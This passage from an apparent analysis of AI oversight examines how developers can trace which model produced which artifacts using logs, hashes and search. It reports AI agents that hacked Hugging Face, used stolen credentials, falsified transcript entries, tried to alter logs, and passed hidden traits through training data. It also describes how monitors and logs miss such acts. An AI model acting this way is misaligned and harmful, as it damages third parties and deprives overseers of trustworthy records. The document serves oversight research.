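
If N's log doesn't mention the notes, the probability that they influenced N depends on how often the log mentions N's influences. Suppose the probability is 50 percent before an investigator checks the log, and the log would never mention the notes if they had no influence. If the log mentions 70 percent of N's influences, the lack of a mention lowers the probability to 23 percent. If it mentions only 25 percent, the probability falls to 43 percent.

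A mention is stronger evidence, but it can also mislead. In Abbas and colleagues' experiment, the four largest models attached citations to 89 to 100 percent of the claims they made from memory, about as often as they did for claims taken from the passages.

Using a rough keyword search, Young found acknowledgments in about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. A developer that saves only an agent's final answers would lose most of these acknowledgments.

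### Ideas that people take from agents

Investigators cannot run any of these tests on a person. If an agent drafted the staff memo with R1's report in its context, an investigator can remove the report and see whether the agent becomes less likely to make the claim. If an employee typed the memo, the investigator has only circumstantial evidence: whether the employee had opened R1's report, whether the memo came later, and how closely the two match.

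A general match is weak evidence of influence, because the employee could have read elsewhere that models answer long questions less honestly. A shared error is much stronger evidence. If a bug in score.py produced an average of 0.613 and the memo contains the same number, the employee almost certainly got it from R1, directly or through someone else. The investigator should therefore look for exact figures and odd mistakes before looking for similar sentences.

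An idea from a conversation with an agent leaves even less to compare. If the developer logged the conversation, an investigator can see whether the agent or the researcher raised the idea first. But the researcher may have had the idea for weeks before the agent suggested it, or may have heard it again from a colleague afterwards.

Asking the researcher helps less than one might expect. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) tested whether people could remember which ideas they had produced with AI and which without. When participants recognized an idea, they remembered its true source only 39 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for elaborations of ideas. Participants who had forgotten an idea's source guessed "AI" 43 percent of the time. If these rates apply equally to ideas from both sources, participants would correctly credit AI with about 65 percent of the AI ideas they recognized (39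 percent from memory and 26 percent from guessing) and wrongly credit themselves with the other 35 percent. A researcher who sincerely denies having taken an idea from M could therefore easily be wrong.

The developer may not need to determine where the memo came from, however, because it can repeat the honesty evaluation with a script that M didn't write and see whether the claim holds. Noticing that the uncited memo needs checking is harder than running that test.

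### Traits that pass through training data

A developer may know that one model was trained on another's output but not how that training affected it. Suppose M had written the 50,000 examples. The settings of the training job would show that C learned from M's text, but experiments on subliminal learning suggest that the developer could read the examples and still miss a problem they passed on to C.

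In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher model a trait, such as a love of owls, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded anything that wasn't a properly formatted list and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that students in this experiment picked owls as their favorite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Traits also passed through code and written reasoning, and number lists from a broadly misaligned teacher made the student misaligned too.

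van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the effect, though it varied widely. A Qwen student whose teacher favored Donald Trump named him in about 78 percent of answers, compared with 0.06 percent for a control student that learned from an ordinary model's lists. But students of teachers that loved elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to distinguish a biased teacher's lists from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance.

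Ordinary prose can carry a trait as well. Gisler and colleagues had a teacher model that loved dolphins paraphrase sentences unrelated to animals, and used a second model to reject any paraphrase that changed the meaning. A student model trained on the paraphrases increased its preference for dolphins by 19.1 points more than a student of a neutral teacher. When the sentences disparaged dolphins, the increase was still 18.1 points. The effect was strong for only two of the five animals, but for those two, a reviewer who read every sentence would have had no reason to reject the data.

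*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes the transfer to a direction in the teacher's internal activations that corresponds to the trait and slightly shifts which tokens the teacher chooses. A student that learns to imitate those choices picks up the same direction. Removing the direction from the teacher's data prevented the transfer. A reviewer looking for suspicious meaning will therefore miss the signal, because it is a slight statistical pattern that affects a particular model.

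Inspecting the data with more technical methods is only partly successful. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, used training data attribution, which estimates how much each example contributed to a chosen behavior. On one Qwen model, the best method separated influential from harmless examples well for a preference for dogs but less well for elephants. On OLMo, ranking whole examples hardly worked except for dogs. A rival method looks for the few tokens where teacher models with different traits would make different predictions. It was usually better at picking out individual tokens, but it requires training those other teacher models.

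Attribution also requires someone to identify the behavior first. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student model may acquire a trait related to the teacher's rather than the same trait, so a test for the known fault could miss what C learned.

A record of origin avoids some of these problems because it doesn't depend on finding the signal. If the developer knows that M wrote the examples, it can test M directly and treat every model that learned from M as suspect. Gisler and colleagues also suggest that tracking provenance and evaluating the teacher may work where filtering fails.

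### When traits fail to pass

The effect is fragile, which could help a developer decide which of M's students to examine first.

| Condition | What happened to the effect |
|---|---|
| Teacher and student have different base models | Usually absent with number lists |
| The developer trains all the student's weights | Disappeared in tests on open models |
| The developer trains a small add-on (LoRA) | Strongest at intermediate sizes; weak if the add-on is too small or too large |
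| The system prompt differs between training and testing | Usually weak or absent |
| The student is a Ministral model | Almost absent |

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports the results on LoRA and system prompts. In one test, a Qwen student named wolves in 50.4 percent of answers with the system prompt it had seen in training, but in 12.9 percent with an empty one. The untrained model's rate was 8.9 percent. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unreliable way to transmit traits.

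Some of these exceptions are less reassuring than they look. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, 2026) cite work in which natural language carried a trait between models with different architectures, though number lists mostly hadn't. They also trained chains of ten students, each on number lists from the model before it. The original teachers mentioned owls in every answer, the first students in 55.6 percent and the tenth in 21.1 percent. With an empty system prompt, the tenth students never mentioned owls, but their internal activations still pointed in the owl direction on every question. Adding one student's shift in activations to an untrained model made that model mention owls. The researchers chose two of the three teachers partly because most of their lists passed the filter, so the chains are not a random sample. Still, they show that passing a behavioral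 test doesn't prove that a model lacks a trait.

A developer that wants to rank M's students by risk needs a record of each student's base model, training method and system prompt. Those details belong to the training job, so M's monitoring logs won't contain them.

In the actual example, M's script only helped select C's training data, and it applied the same fixed rule to every example, so there was less opportunity for a hidden trait to pass to C. The possibility isn't absurd, because Weckbecker and colleagues cite work in which traits passed through simple preference labels. The more obvious danger is an ordinary bug in score.py, which the developer can look for by reading the script.

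### What logs can establish

| Possible influence | What an investigator can learn from the logs |
|---|---|
| An agent read a file before writing something | Established, if the log contains the whole context |
| The file changed what the agent wrote | Suggested by a mention in the chain of thought or a large removal score; easily missed if the information had several copies |
| A person repeated an agent's finding | Suggested by shared figures or errors; missed if the person reworded a general claim |
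| A person used an agent's idea | Suggested if the agent raised it first in a logged conversation; otherwise missed |
| A model learned from another model's outputs | Established if the logs or training records identify the data and its author |
| A trait passed through those outputs | Missed, even if someone reads all the data |

The third premise therefore holds better for exposure than for influence. An investigator can often show that a model had access to M's work, but much less often that the work influenced it. When M comes under suspicion, the developer will usually have to use exposure to choose what to check, then test the memo's claim and C's behavior directly.

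## Missing and altered records

Tracing exposure still depends on having the right logs, with nothing important missing or false. The fourth premise therefore combines three properties that can fail separately: coverage (whether the developer logged the run), completeness (whether the log contains everything that happened in the run), and integrity (whether the entries are true).

| Property | How it could fail for R1 | What the investigator would find |
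|---|---|---|
| Coverage | M ran on an engineer's laptop, outside the logging system | No log |
| Completeness | The log stops before M saves score.py | What looks like an abandoned task |
| Integrity | The log contains the wrong text for score.py | A log that looks normal |

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a financial auditing standard that separates occurrence (the recorded events happened) from completeness (the record includes every event). If a log stops early, every event in it may have happened, but the log is incomplete.

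Coverage here means which runs were logged, whether or not they were monitored. OpenAI had transcripts of the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face even though its monitors had focused on other work. Gaps in the logs are unlikely to be random. OpenAI's coding monitors mostly missed bespoke and local setups, which are also where a researcher might try out an unusual idea.

### Why a gap does more harm to lineage than to monitoring

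A monitor can raise an alarm without a complete record of a run. If M had spent R1 searching for passwords, several steps would probably have shown it. Suppose 10 percent of all steps are missing from the log at random and the misbehavior is visible in five steps. The monitor would miss all five in only 1 run in 100,000. But if M saves a file once, the record of that save will be missing in 1 run in 10.

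Real gaps usually remove a continuous stretch of a log, and one gap could remove all five steps, so the monitor's odds are worse than this. A developer can discover a model's bad habit from any run in which it appears, whereas only R1's log can directly show M writing score.py.

Suppose R1's log stops at 09:02, after M listed the folder but before it saved score.py. The monitor reads a short, harmless run and correctly passes it. Years later, an investigator searches the logs for a distinctive line from the script and finds it only in R2, where N opened the file. Because the Git history contains only the engineer's commits, the investigator could easily conclude that the engineer wrote all 120 lines, which is worse than not knowing who wrote them.

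The 40,000 examples and classifier C then also lose their connection to M, because that connection ran through score.py. The missing part of the log also contained M's conclusion about long questions, so nothing connects the staff memo to R1 either. An investigator might notice that R1's prompt asked for this kind of script and that the log has no closing message. Those clues would make R1 a good candidate for the script's source, but they wouldn't show which lines M wrote.

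### What the Hugging Face transcripts were missing

Most of the transcripts from the Hugging Face attack seemed to have small gaps like these, partly because of resets of the container, the isolated environment in which an agent runs its commands. METR estimated that 3 to 4 percent of the activity was lost to resets, after lowering an initial figure of 7.5 percent. OpenAI redacted the reasons for the correction, so outsiders can't check it.

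Two of the 100 messages in the tracing test, both written by the same agent, came from periods lost to resets. The messages were still on the board, but neither the transcript nor the agent's context still had a record of the agent writing them. The agent later remarked in its chain of thought that it saw messages of its own that it didn't remember sending.

Other transcripts ended too soon. Three messages appeared on the board 30 minutes, two hours and about three and a half hours after the last entry in their likely authors' transcripts. METR doesn't know how many transcripts stopped early.

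When the end of a record is missing, the loss can matter more than its length suggests, because agents often save their results and state their conclusions at the end of a run. The investigators found less evidence than they expected of agents submitting final answers, which they attribute partly to missing endings and partly to the sudden shutdown of many important agents on July 12.

### Logs that leave things out by accident or by design

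Ordinary software faults can also remove entries. *Hearsay* (2026) compares what agents did with the records written by their harnesses, the software that passes a model's calls to its tools. Of 395 records, 33 (about 8 percent) would mislead a reader. SWE-agent produced 31 of these, and 27 of those 31 lacked at least one tool call the model had made. A related harness, mini-SWE-agent, produced no misleading records.

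Another fault was that logs stored the harness's own text, such as a notice that time had run out, as if the model had written it. An investigator could then attribute words to M that it never produced. These faults were heavily concentrated in one harness, so a developer could test each harness it uses to find out which of its old logs to treat with caution.

Some logs omit details by design because they serve a different purpose. Dynamo, NVIDIA's software for running models on servers, can record every request that an agent makes to a model. NVIDIA's *Agent Tracing* describes this output as "best-effort profiling data, not an audit log". Engineers use it to find out where an agent spends its time, which doesn't require the text of a file.

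The feature is off by default. When turned on, it stores the name and identifier of each tool call but intentionally leaves out the arguments, which are the details the model passes to the tool. For R1, it would show that M called a tool for saving files, but not the name score.py or any of the 120 lines. A developer can keep the full text with a separate audit function. Without that text, a developer could have years of records for every run and still be unable to match any files, so anyone planning to rely on old logs should first check what kind they are.

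### Reconstructing missing times

OpenAI told the investigators that it didn't have enough time or computing power to reconstruct the missing timestamps of individual actions, so METR estimated them by assuming that every message between two known times took equally long. If step 10 happened at 09:00 and step 30 at 09:10, this method puts step 20 at 09:05. But if step 11 waited eight minutes for a training job and the other 19 steps split the remaining two minutes evenly, step 20 happened at about 09:09.

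The investigators' large test of these estimates relied on times shown in the transcripts, so it couldn't show whether they had read those times correctly. To check, they asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. The transcripts showed times for ten of these, and the investigators' readings were right to within a few seconds. They had estimated the other ten times from nearby entries, and were right to within a few minutes.

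That is accurate enough to work out the order of events over several days, but it may not be enough to identify a model. In the alias example, M saved score.py only 50 seconds before the switch from M-1 to M-2. About one estimate in ten in the large test was off by a minute or more, and an error that large in the wrong direction would make the script look like M-2's work.

Inaccurate time estimates can also make effects appear to come before their causes. METR found one event that seemed to have happened before the message board existed, although it belonged to a project that grew out of the board. The investigators suspect that the estimated time was far off, that the transcript was out of order, or that they had misinterpreted the event. A developer can avoid having to estimate times by recording the time of each action during the run.

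### Falsified entries

METR estimates that agents falsified entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts, all of them small in scale and easy to spot. The investigators warn that a sufficiently ambitious and successful falsification might not be visible in the transcript. They doubt this happened, because they would have expected to find some attempts of intermediate skill as well, and they found none. They also saw no messages in which agents announced such a success, though they didn't search thoroughly.

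The argument from intermediate attempts is fairly strong for these agents because they developed their methods by trial and error and discussed them openly. It would be weaker for a model that could succeed on its first attempt and had no reason to discuss its method.

Many agents also tried to delete or change existing log entries. METR found no successful attempts during the period it studied, which ended on July 13, but it couldn't rule them out. Between then and July 19, agents broke into more of OpenAI's infrastructure, which might have given them new ways to reach the logs.

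OpenAI is more confident, stating that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This seems to conflict with the falsified entries in the transcripts that the investigators read, unless the monitors use a different record or OpenAI meant only changes to existing entries. The investigators also relied on OpenAI's assurance that it hadn't redacted the transcripts, although they noticed no sign that it had.

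The agents had a specific motive because they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. M had no obvious reason to falsify anything in R1, where it was writing a script that nobody was grading. But models might have a reason to make their logs misleading if they learned that their developer was using logs to decide which models' work to discard.

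### Comparing the transcript with independent records

The remedy for both gaps and falsehoods is to compare the transcript with a record that neither the agent nor its harness wrote. Zhao illustrates this with an invented company that claims a person approves every email its agent sends to outsiders. The company has three sets of records: the agent's log, those of a server that issues permissions, and those of the gateway through which all email leaves the company.

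For the first email, the records match. The permission server recorded a person's approval at 10:02:11, and the gateway recorded delivery to the same recipient at 10:02:15, with an attachment whose hash matched the approved file. For the second, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window, but the permission server recorded no approval. If the server's log is complete, this contradicts the company's claim. For the third, the company lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage, so nobody can determine whether a person approved the email.

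An investigator could check score.py in the same way, using Git, file hashes and the logs of the server that stores the project's files.

| R1's transcript | Independent record | What the comparison suggests |
|---|---|---|
| M saves score.py | Git has a file with the same hash | The file existed as the transcript shows it |
| M saves score.py | Git has only a version with 30 different lines | Someone edited the file, or the transcript is wrong |
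| M saves score.py | The file server never received it | The save failed, the server's log is incomplete, or the entry is false |
| No save | The file server received score.py from R1 at 09:03:40 | The transcript is incomplete |

A disagreement between records therefore needs explaining, but it does not necessarily show which record is wrong. In the second row, both records may be correct, because the engineer edited the script after M saved it.

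Even a sparse performance log can help, because the server that runs the model writes it. NVIDIA's identifiers match those in Harbor's format, so an investigator can join the two logs. A complete Dynamo trace of R1 would list four requests to M, whereas the log that stops at 09:02 contains only one of M's replies. The trace would also give the token count of each missing reply, and a reply of about 1,200 tokens would fit a 120-line script.

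Comparisons of this kind helped connect the attack on Hugging Face to OpenAI. On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored in an account with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the break-in. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. Each company had found its evidence without the other's logs, so the match was unlikely to be a coincidence.

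*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face on how it reconstructed the attack in more detail. The company recovered about 17,600 actions from logs the agents had left on a machine they used, and compared them with its own server logs. As the victim, Hugging Face had no interest in making the agents look better or worse than they were.

Records can be less independent than they look. According to OpenAI, many of its research workloads used the same credential to reach the software server, so a record of the credential used wouldn't identify the agent. By July 19, agents had also gained administrator access to the system that ran this server. The investigators received a copy of the message board made after that date, so METR couldn't rule out that agents had changed it. Similarly, if M could rewrite the project's Git history, agreement between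 Git and R1's transcript would be weaker evidence.

Independent records matter most for a list of everything M made, because they can reveal runs missing from the list. Zhao's rule for claims about every action would require proof of the list's completeness to come from a record that each relevant action had to pass through. If the model server counted 5,000 sessions with M and the archive contains 4,900 logs, at least 100 logs are missing.

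The fourth premise is therefore unlikely to hold in full for any large collection of monitoring logs. An investigator can still answer many questions about a single artifact if another system recorded the same event. But the investigator should call a list of a model's work complete only after checking it against an outside count.

### What hash chains prove

Some developers protect logs with a hash chain. In the version that *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes, each hash depends on the entry's contents, its number and the previous entry's hash, so changing or deleting an old entry breaks the chain. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute every hash, which would be detectable only if another party had kept a copy of an earlier hash. Even then, the chain proves only that the entries haven't changed since that copy was made. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) cautions that such a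 proof doesn't establish who wrote an entry or whether it was true, and *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. The chain would be intact even if the harness had never recorded M's call to save score.py.

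## Searching very large collections of transcripts

Even if R1's log is complete and accurate, an investigator has to find it, along with the logs of every run that built on it. The fifth premise is that this is possible in an archive of perhaps tens of millions of logs. An investigator who starts with a hash or a line of code may find R1's log in minutes, but a reworded idea is much harder to search for.

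### Four ways to search

The fastest method is to look a value up in an index, a table prepared in advance that lists the logs in which each value occurs. If the developer has indexed its logs by checkpoint, one query returns every run that used M-2. This method works only for the kinds of values the index was built to include.

Exact text search looks for a string of characters anywhere in the logs, such as the name of a function in score.py. It can also look for a pattern, such as "score" followed by any number. It works on the raw logs and needs no language model. At about four characters per token, 10 million runs of 400,000 tokens contain roughly 16 terabytes of text. A hundred computers that each read a gigabyte per second could scan this in under three minutes. But the search misses anything that has been reworded.

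Semantic search compares passages by meaning. A small model converts the query and each passage into lists of numbers, which are similar for text about similar things, and the software returns the passages whose lists are closest to the query's. An investigator who starts from the staff memo could search for its claim and find R1's closing message, even if the two share few words. The results would also include other runs that discussed honesty and question length.

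Finally, a language model can read each log and answer a question about it, such as whether the agent relied on M's conclusion. This is the most flexible method and by far the most expensive.

| Method | Who made score.py? | What else did M make? | What did others build on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index | Finds R1 if the index includes file hashes | Lists M's runs if it includes checkpoints | Finds R2 if it includes the files each run read |
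| Exact text search | Usually finds R1 from a distinctive line | Lists M's runs if every log names the checkpoint | Finds runs that name or quote the script |
| Semantic search | Suggests runs that wrote similar scripts | Little use | Suggests runs and documents that repeat a conclusion |
| Reading by a language model | Works, but rarely worth the cost | Little use unless the log names the checkpoint | Can also find reworded uses, with some errors |

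Finding what others built usually takes several searches in a row. A search for score.py leads to R2, whose log contains the name kept.csv. The investigator can then search for kept.csv, which leads to classifier C if the settings of its training job are in the archive, and then for runs that used C. With an index, each round takes seconds. A language model that read the whole archive in the first round might have to read it all again, because the training job's mention of kept.csv would not have seemed relevant yet.

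### The cost of reading everything

Reading 10 million runs of 400,000 tokens each means processing 4 trillion tokens. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, one reading costs $4 million, and at $5 it costs $20 million. A large AI company could afford that for a serious incident, but probably not for every doubtful script.

The permitted processing rate also affects how long a search takes. METR started its work on the Hugging Face attack with permission to process 40 million tokens per minute, which OpenAI later raised to 180 million and then 400 million. Reading the 4 trillion tokens would take more than two months at the first rate and about a week at the last.

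Narrowing the collection first saves a lot of work. Suppose M carried out one run in 50, and 500 runs mention score.py by name.

| What the language model reads | Runs | Tokens | Cost at 1 dollar per million | Time at 400 million tokens per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole archive | 10,000,000 | 4 trillion | 4,000,000 dollars | About 7 days |
| All runs by M | 200,000 | 80 billion | 80,000 dollars | 3 hours 20 minutes |
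| Runs that mention score.py | 500 | 200 million | 200 dollars | 30 seconds |

These figures assume that the model reads each log once and that nobody checks its answers. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 in credits on roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about $300 per transcript, compared with 40 cents per run in the calculation above. Most of the difference probably comes from the length of the transcripts, which often ran to many millions of tokens, and from how many times models went through them. At $300 each, 10 million runs would cost $3 billion, so an investigator can afford this kind of analysis only for a small part of an archive.

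Developers can still read very large numbers of logs if the question is important enough. After the attack, OpenAI searched the reasoning, actions and final outputs of millions of past training and evaluation runs for misaligned behavior.

### Why most hits may be false

Suppose that 10,000 of the 10 million runs built on M's work. A language model classifies every run. It catches 95 percent of the relevant runs (its recall) and wrongly flags 1 percent of the irrelevant ones.

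| | Runs | Flagged by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 10,000 | 9,500 |
| Irrelevant | 9,990,000 | 99,900 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 109,400 |

Only about 9 percent of the flagged runs are relevant, although the model is right about 99 percent of the time. At five minutes per run, checking them all would take one person more than 9,000 hours, or over four years of full-time work. The search would also have missed 500 relevant runs.

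Running a second classifier on the flagged runs could help a great deal if its errors were independent of the first one's. If it were also equally accurate, it would keep 9,025 relevant runs and 999 irrelevant ones, making the list 90 percent correct. But two readings by the same model aren't independent. If the model misclassified a log once, perhaps because another project also had a file called score.py, it is likely to misclassify that log again.

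Narrowing the archive before running the classifier is more dependable. If an index can reduce the 10 million runs to 100,000 without losing any relevant ones, the original classifier wrongly flags only 900 of them, and 91 percent of its hits are correct.

Searches for rare events in the Hugging Face data also returned many false positives. METR searched for agents that had considered warning humans about the hacking and got 10 hits, of which only 3 to 6 were real. It also used text patterns to find messages that agents had set up to be sent automatically when the scorer examined their work. That search returned 351 entries, most of which METR expects to be false positives.

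### How the investigators found the right transcripts

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in the tests that led to the attack, so it first had to decide which transcripts to give the investigators. It selected the first 285 or so by looking for signs of intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems and of the vulnerabilities the agents had used. OpenAI later estimated that these transcripts contained only about 30 percent of the relevant activity.

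In mid-August OpenAI supplied the results of a much simpler search. It had looked for transcripts from July 7 to July 13 that contained the name of the message board's folder followed by "zz", the letters that agents began their messages with. This one pattern matched 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first collection. They covered nearly all the agents that had used the board.

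The pattern worked well because almost any use of the board left that text in the agent's transcript, whatever the agent was writing about. A developer looking for users of M's script could similarly search for the path of the shared folder that contains it. But the earlier search had also included the pattern's text among its signs, so the choice of words doesn't fully explain the difference. OpenAI may have required several signs at once or searched fewer runs.

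Exact search was only the first stage. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the board joined the attack, so a match with the pattern identified an attacker less than 60 percent of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol then read the transcripts to work out which agents had taken part.

The pattern would also miss any agent that communicated only through other channels, such as a different folder or an outside service. OpenAI estimates that the folder held at least 95 percent of the unsanctioned messages that agents exchanged through the software server. That figure is reassuring, but calculating it required a search for the other channels.

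### What the AI analysts got wrong

The investigators used Sol to search the full collection twelve times, each time for a different behavior. Sol read every transcript in sections short enough to process at once, listed the relevant entries, explained them, and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other Sol agents read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the rest, consulted some of the transcripts, and wrote reports.

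The results depended heavily on the question and on how its terms were defined. An early search for deception missed the falsified tool calls altogether. A later search for tampering led to at least 96 transcripts with falsified calls but still missed some, including those of the agent that had founded the message board. Under a narrow definition, at least 20 percent of the agents showed an "interest in tampering", whereas earlier, looser criteria had given estimates of around 50 percent.

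This would be a serious problem for tracing lineage. An investigator who asks whether each run "used M's work" might miss an agent that had copied the scoring rule from score.py into its own program. Testing the question first on a few known cases, such as R2, would help reveal such gaps.

The analysts also made errors that a careful person would probably have avoided. One left out a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol tended to accept the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-looking description, and the analyst didn't make clear that this was deceptive. An analyst reading R1 might likewise accept M's statement that score.py worked.

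METR thinks that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that people could not have done a similar investigation in the time available. The analysts' output alone came to well over a thousand pages, which was too much for the investigators to read, and they had no time to make much use of the results of three of the twelve searches.

METR also couldn't rule out that Sol had lied to it. Sol had taken part in the attack, and the transcripts it was reading were full of agents helping one another. METR found no specific case of lying but isn't confident that it would have noticed one. A developer that no longer trusts M should therefore avoid using M, or a model trained from it, to search for M's work. If most of the developer's models come from the same base, it may have to use an older model or one from another company.

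### How long OpenAI took to identify its own agents

The attack is also a rare case in which a developer had to discover that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI's technical report gives the dates.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 27 | A security tool flags unusual network activity. Staff trace it to an ExploitGym test and an improvised message board, but advise that there is no need to stop the test |
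| July 11 | Agents obtain confidential data from a Hugging Face server and later run commands there |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that someone has broken in |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the break-in affected its own data |
| July 19 | A security tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects this activity to the break-in |

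OpenAI made the connection nine days after the first theft of data and four days after Hugging Face's announcement. Its investigation of the July 19 alert took only about a day. The decisive evidence was a match between exact strings, such as credentials, in the two companies' records, so no one had to read the agents' reasoning.

Most of the delay came before anyone started looking for OpenAI's agents. OpenAI already had the transcripts on July 17. Searching them for signs of an intrusion at Hugging Face, as it later did for the investigators, might have found the agents that day. But the company was treating itself as a possible victim, so it had no reason to search its own agents' transcripts.

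OpenAI says that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The claim is plausible, though OpenAI expanded this monitoring after learning what the agents had done. The claim applies to conspicuous attacks, not to uneventful runs like R1.

### Finding the faulty step in a log

After finding R1's log, the investigator may also need to search within it. If score.py gives wrong results, the developer will want to know where M went wrong, because the same mistake may have affected other files. Researchers call this kind of search failure attribution, and it is much harder than finding a known piece of text.

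Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the step to look for as the decisive error. Take a failed run, replace one mistaken action with a correct one, and adjust the later steps to follow from it. If the run now succeeds, the mistake was decisive. If several mistakes pass this test, the earliest counts:

decisive step = the smallest *t* for which correcting step *t* turns failure into success

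If M introduced a bug at step 3 and reported a false conclusion at step 5, step 3 is the decisive error, but a reader who notices the false conclusion could easily blame step 5. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against blaming the last visible error and notes that one complete log may support several explanations of a failure.

Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent about 84 hours, or some 27 minutes per task, marking the decisive errors, and were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their first judgments. The researchers then had language models look for the same errors by reading the whole log at once, going through it step by step, or repeatedly choosing the half that contained the mistake. The best method for identifying the responsible agent was right 53.5 percent of the time, and the best for finding the exact step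 was right 14.2 percent of the time. On logs from a hand-built system, the highest accuracy for finding the step was 8.77 percent.

In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) marked 841 errors in 148 logs of agents that searched the web or repaired software, and asked models to find and classify all of them. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11 percent on identifying both the location and the type of error. Some logs were too long for the models to read in one piece.

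Later methods do better, mostly by giving the model less to read. *FALAT* (2026) follows the dependencies between steps instead of treating the log as one long text. It found the exact step in 46.0 percent of logs from automatically generated systems and 29.1 percent of those from hand-built ones, compared with 38.8 and 18.9 percent for Claude Sonnet 4, the strongest model working alone. Its misses were typically close. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) removes irrelevant details before a model looks for the error. Its best combination of methods found the right agent in 72.3 percent of cases and the right step in 50.0 percent. The same filter raised GPT-5's accuracy on the exact step by 13.6 percentage points.

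Newer models may well improve on these scores. Models may also already detect more errors than they report. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) investigates this possibility because direct prompting still gives poor results. For now, a developer shouldn't rely on a model's unchecked answer about which step caused a fault.

METR's tracing test succeeded far more often, even though many of its transcripts were very long. This was probably because the AI agent already had the text it was looking for and could check any match against it. Investigators should therefore turn a question about cause into a search for specific text wherever they can. For example, to find where the bug in score.py began, they can look for the first tool call that contains the faulty line.

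### Building an index while the agents work

A developer can avoid much of this work by indexing each log as it writes it. When M saves score.py, the software already has the file's contents, the path and the run's identifier, so computing a hash and adding a row to a table costs almost nothing. The most useful fields for lineage are these:

| Field | What an investigator can do with it |
|---|---|
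| Run identifier, times and parent run | Find the log, including those of sub-agents |
| Exact checkpoint for each model call | List all the work of M-2 |
| Path and hash of each file written | Go from score.py to R1 |
| Path and hash of each file read or loaded | Go from score.py to R2 |
| Commits, package versions and saved notes | Follow work into other projects and later runs |
| Short summary of the run's conclusions | Go from the staff memo to R1 |

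The checkpoint field would have been useful to OpenAI in July. By July 23, its staff had reported that all work with the model family behind the attack had stopped. But they later found another checkpoint from that family, which had been receiving little traffic, and shut it down on July 29. They were looking for models in current use, which should be easier than listing everything a model did over two years.

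A developer that starts late can still use an ordinary program to recover some of these fields, such as the hash of score.py, but only if the log contains the necessary details.

A language model can build the index afterwards, but less accurately. For the message board, METR had Sol go through each section of a transcript and pick out the five most important messages that the agent wrote and the ten most important that it read. Matching the two lists showed which agents had read whose messages. The index contained about 110,000 seemingly distinct messages, which METR considers an overcount. Some were duplicates, but more were probably messages that agents had tried and failed to post. A record made by the server at the time would have included only messages that were actually posted.

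The summary is the only field that needs a language model, but a monitor that already reads the whole run could write it. At 200 tokens each, summaries of 10 million runs would total 2 billion tokens, a two-thousandth of the full archive, and would cost 20,000 dollars to write even at 10 dollars per million tokens. A semantic search over the summaries could then find R1 from the memo, provided that the monitor had included M's conclusion about long questions.

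## The cost of storage, privacy and how long logs are kept

An investigator can search for R1's log only if the developer still has it. The sixth premise is that a developer can keep logs for long enough without unacceptable expense or loss of privacy. Privacy is a harder problem than expense because monitoring requires a log for minutes or days, while an investigator may need it years later, and anyone who breaks into the archive in the meantime can read all of it.

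### How much space the text takes up

Suppose an agent calls its model 200 times in a run, and each call adds 2,000 tokens to the context. Stored once, the text comes to 400,000 tokens. But the agent's software typically sends the whole context again with every call, so a system that saves each request in full stores 2,000 tokens for the first call, 4,000 for the second and 400,000 for the last:

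2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) = 2,000 × 20,100 = 40.2 million tokens

At about 4 bytes per token, the same run takes up 1.6 megabytes in one system and 161 megabytes in the other. Ten million such runs take up 16 terabytes in the first system, as estimated earlier, and 1.6 petabytes (1,600 terabytes) in the second.

Amazon's storage service S3, for example, charges a standard monthly rate of 2.3 cents per gigabyte for the first 50 terabytes, 2.2 cents for the next 450 and 2.1 cents after that, according to Toor, of the storage company Cloudian. Amazon charges much less for data that customers rarely need (Kanani, 2026, *AWS S3 Glacier Pricing in 2026*). The table applies these rates to both archives.

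| Storage tier | 16 TB, dollars per month | 1.6 PB, dollars per month | Time to retrieve data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 368 | 34,150 | Milliseconds |
| Glacier Instant Retrieval | 64 | 6,400 | Milliseconds |
| Glacier Flexible Retrieval | 58 | 5,760 | 3 to 5 hours |
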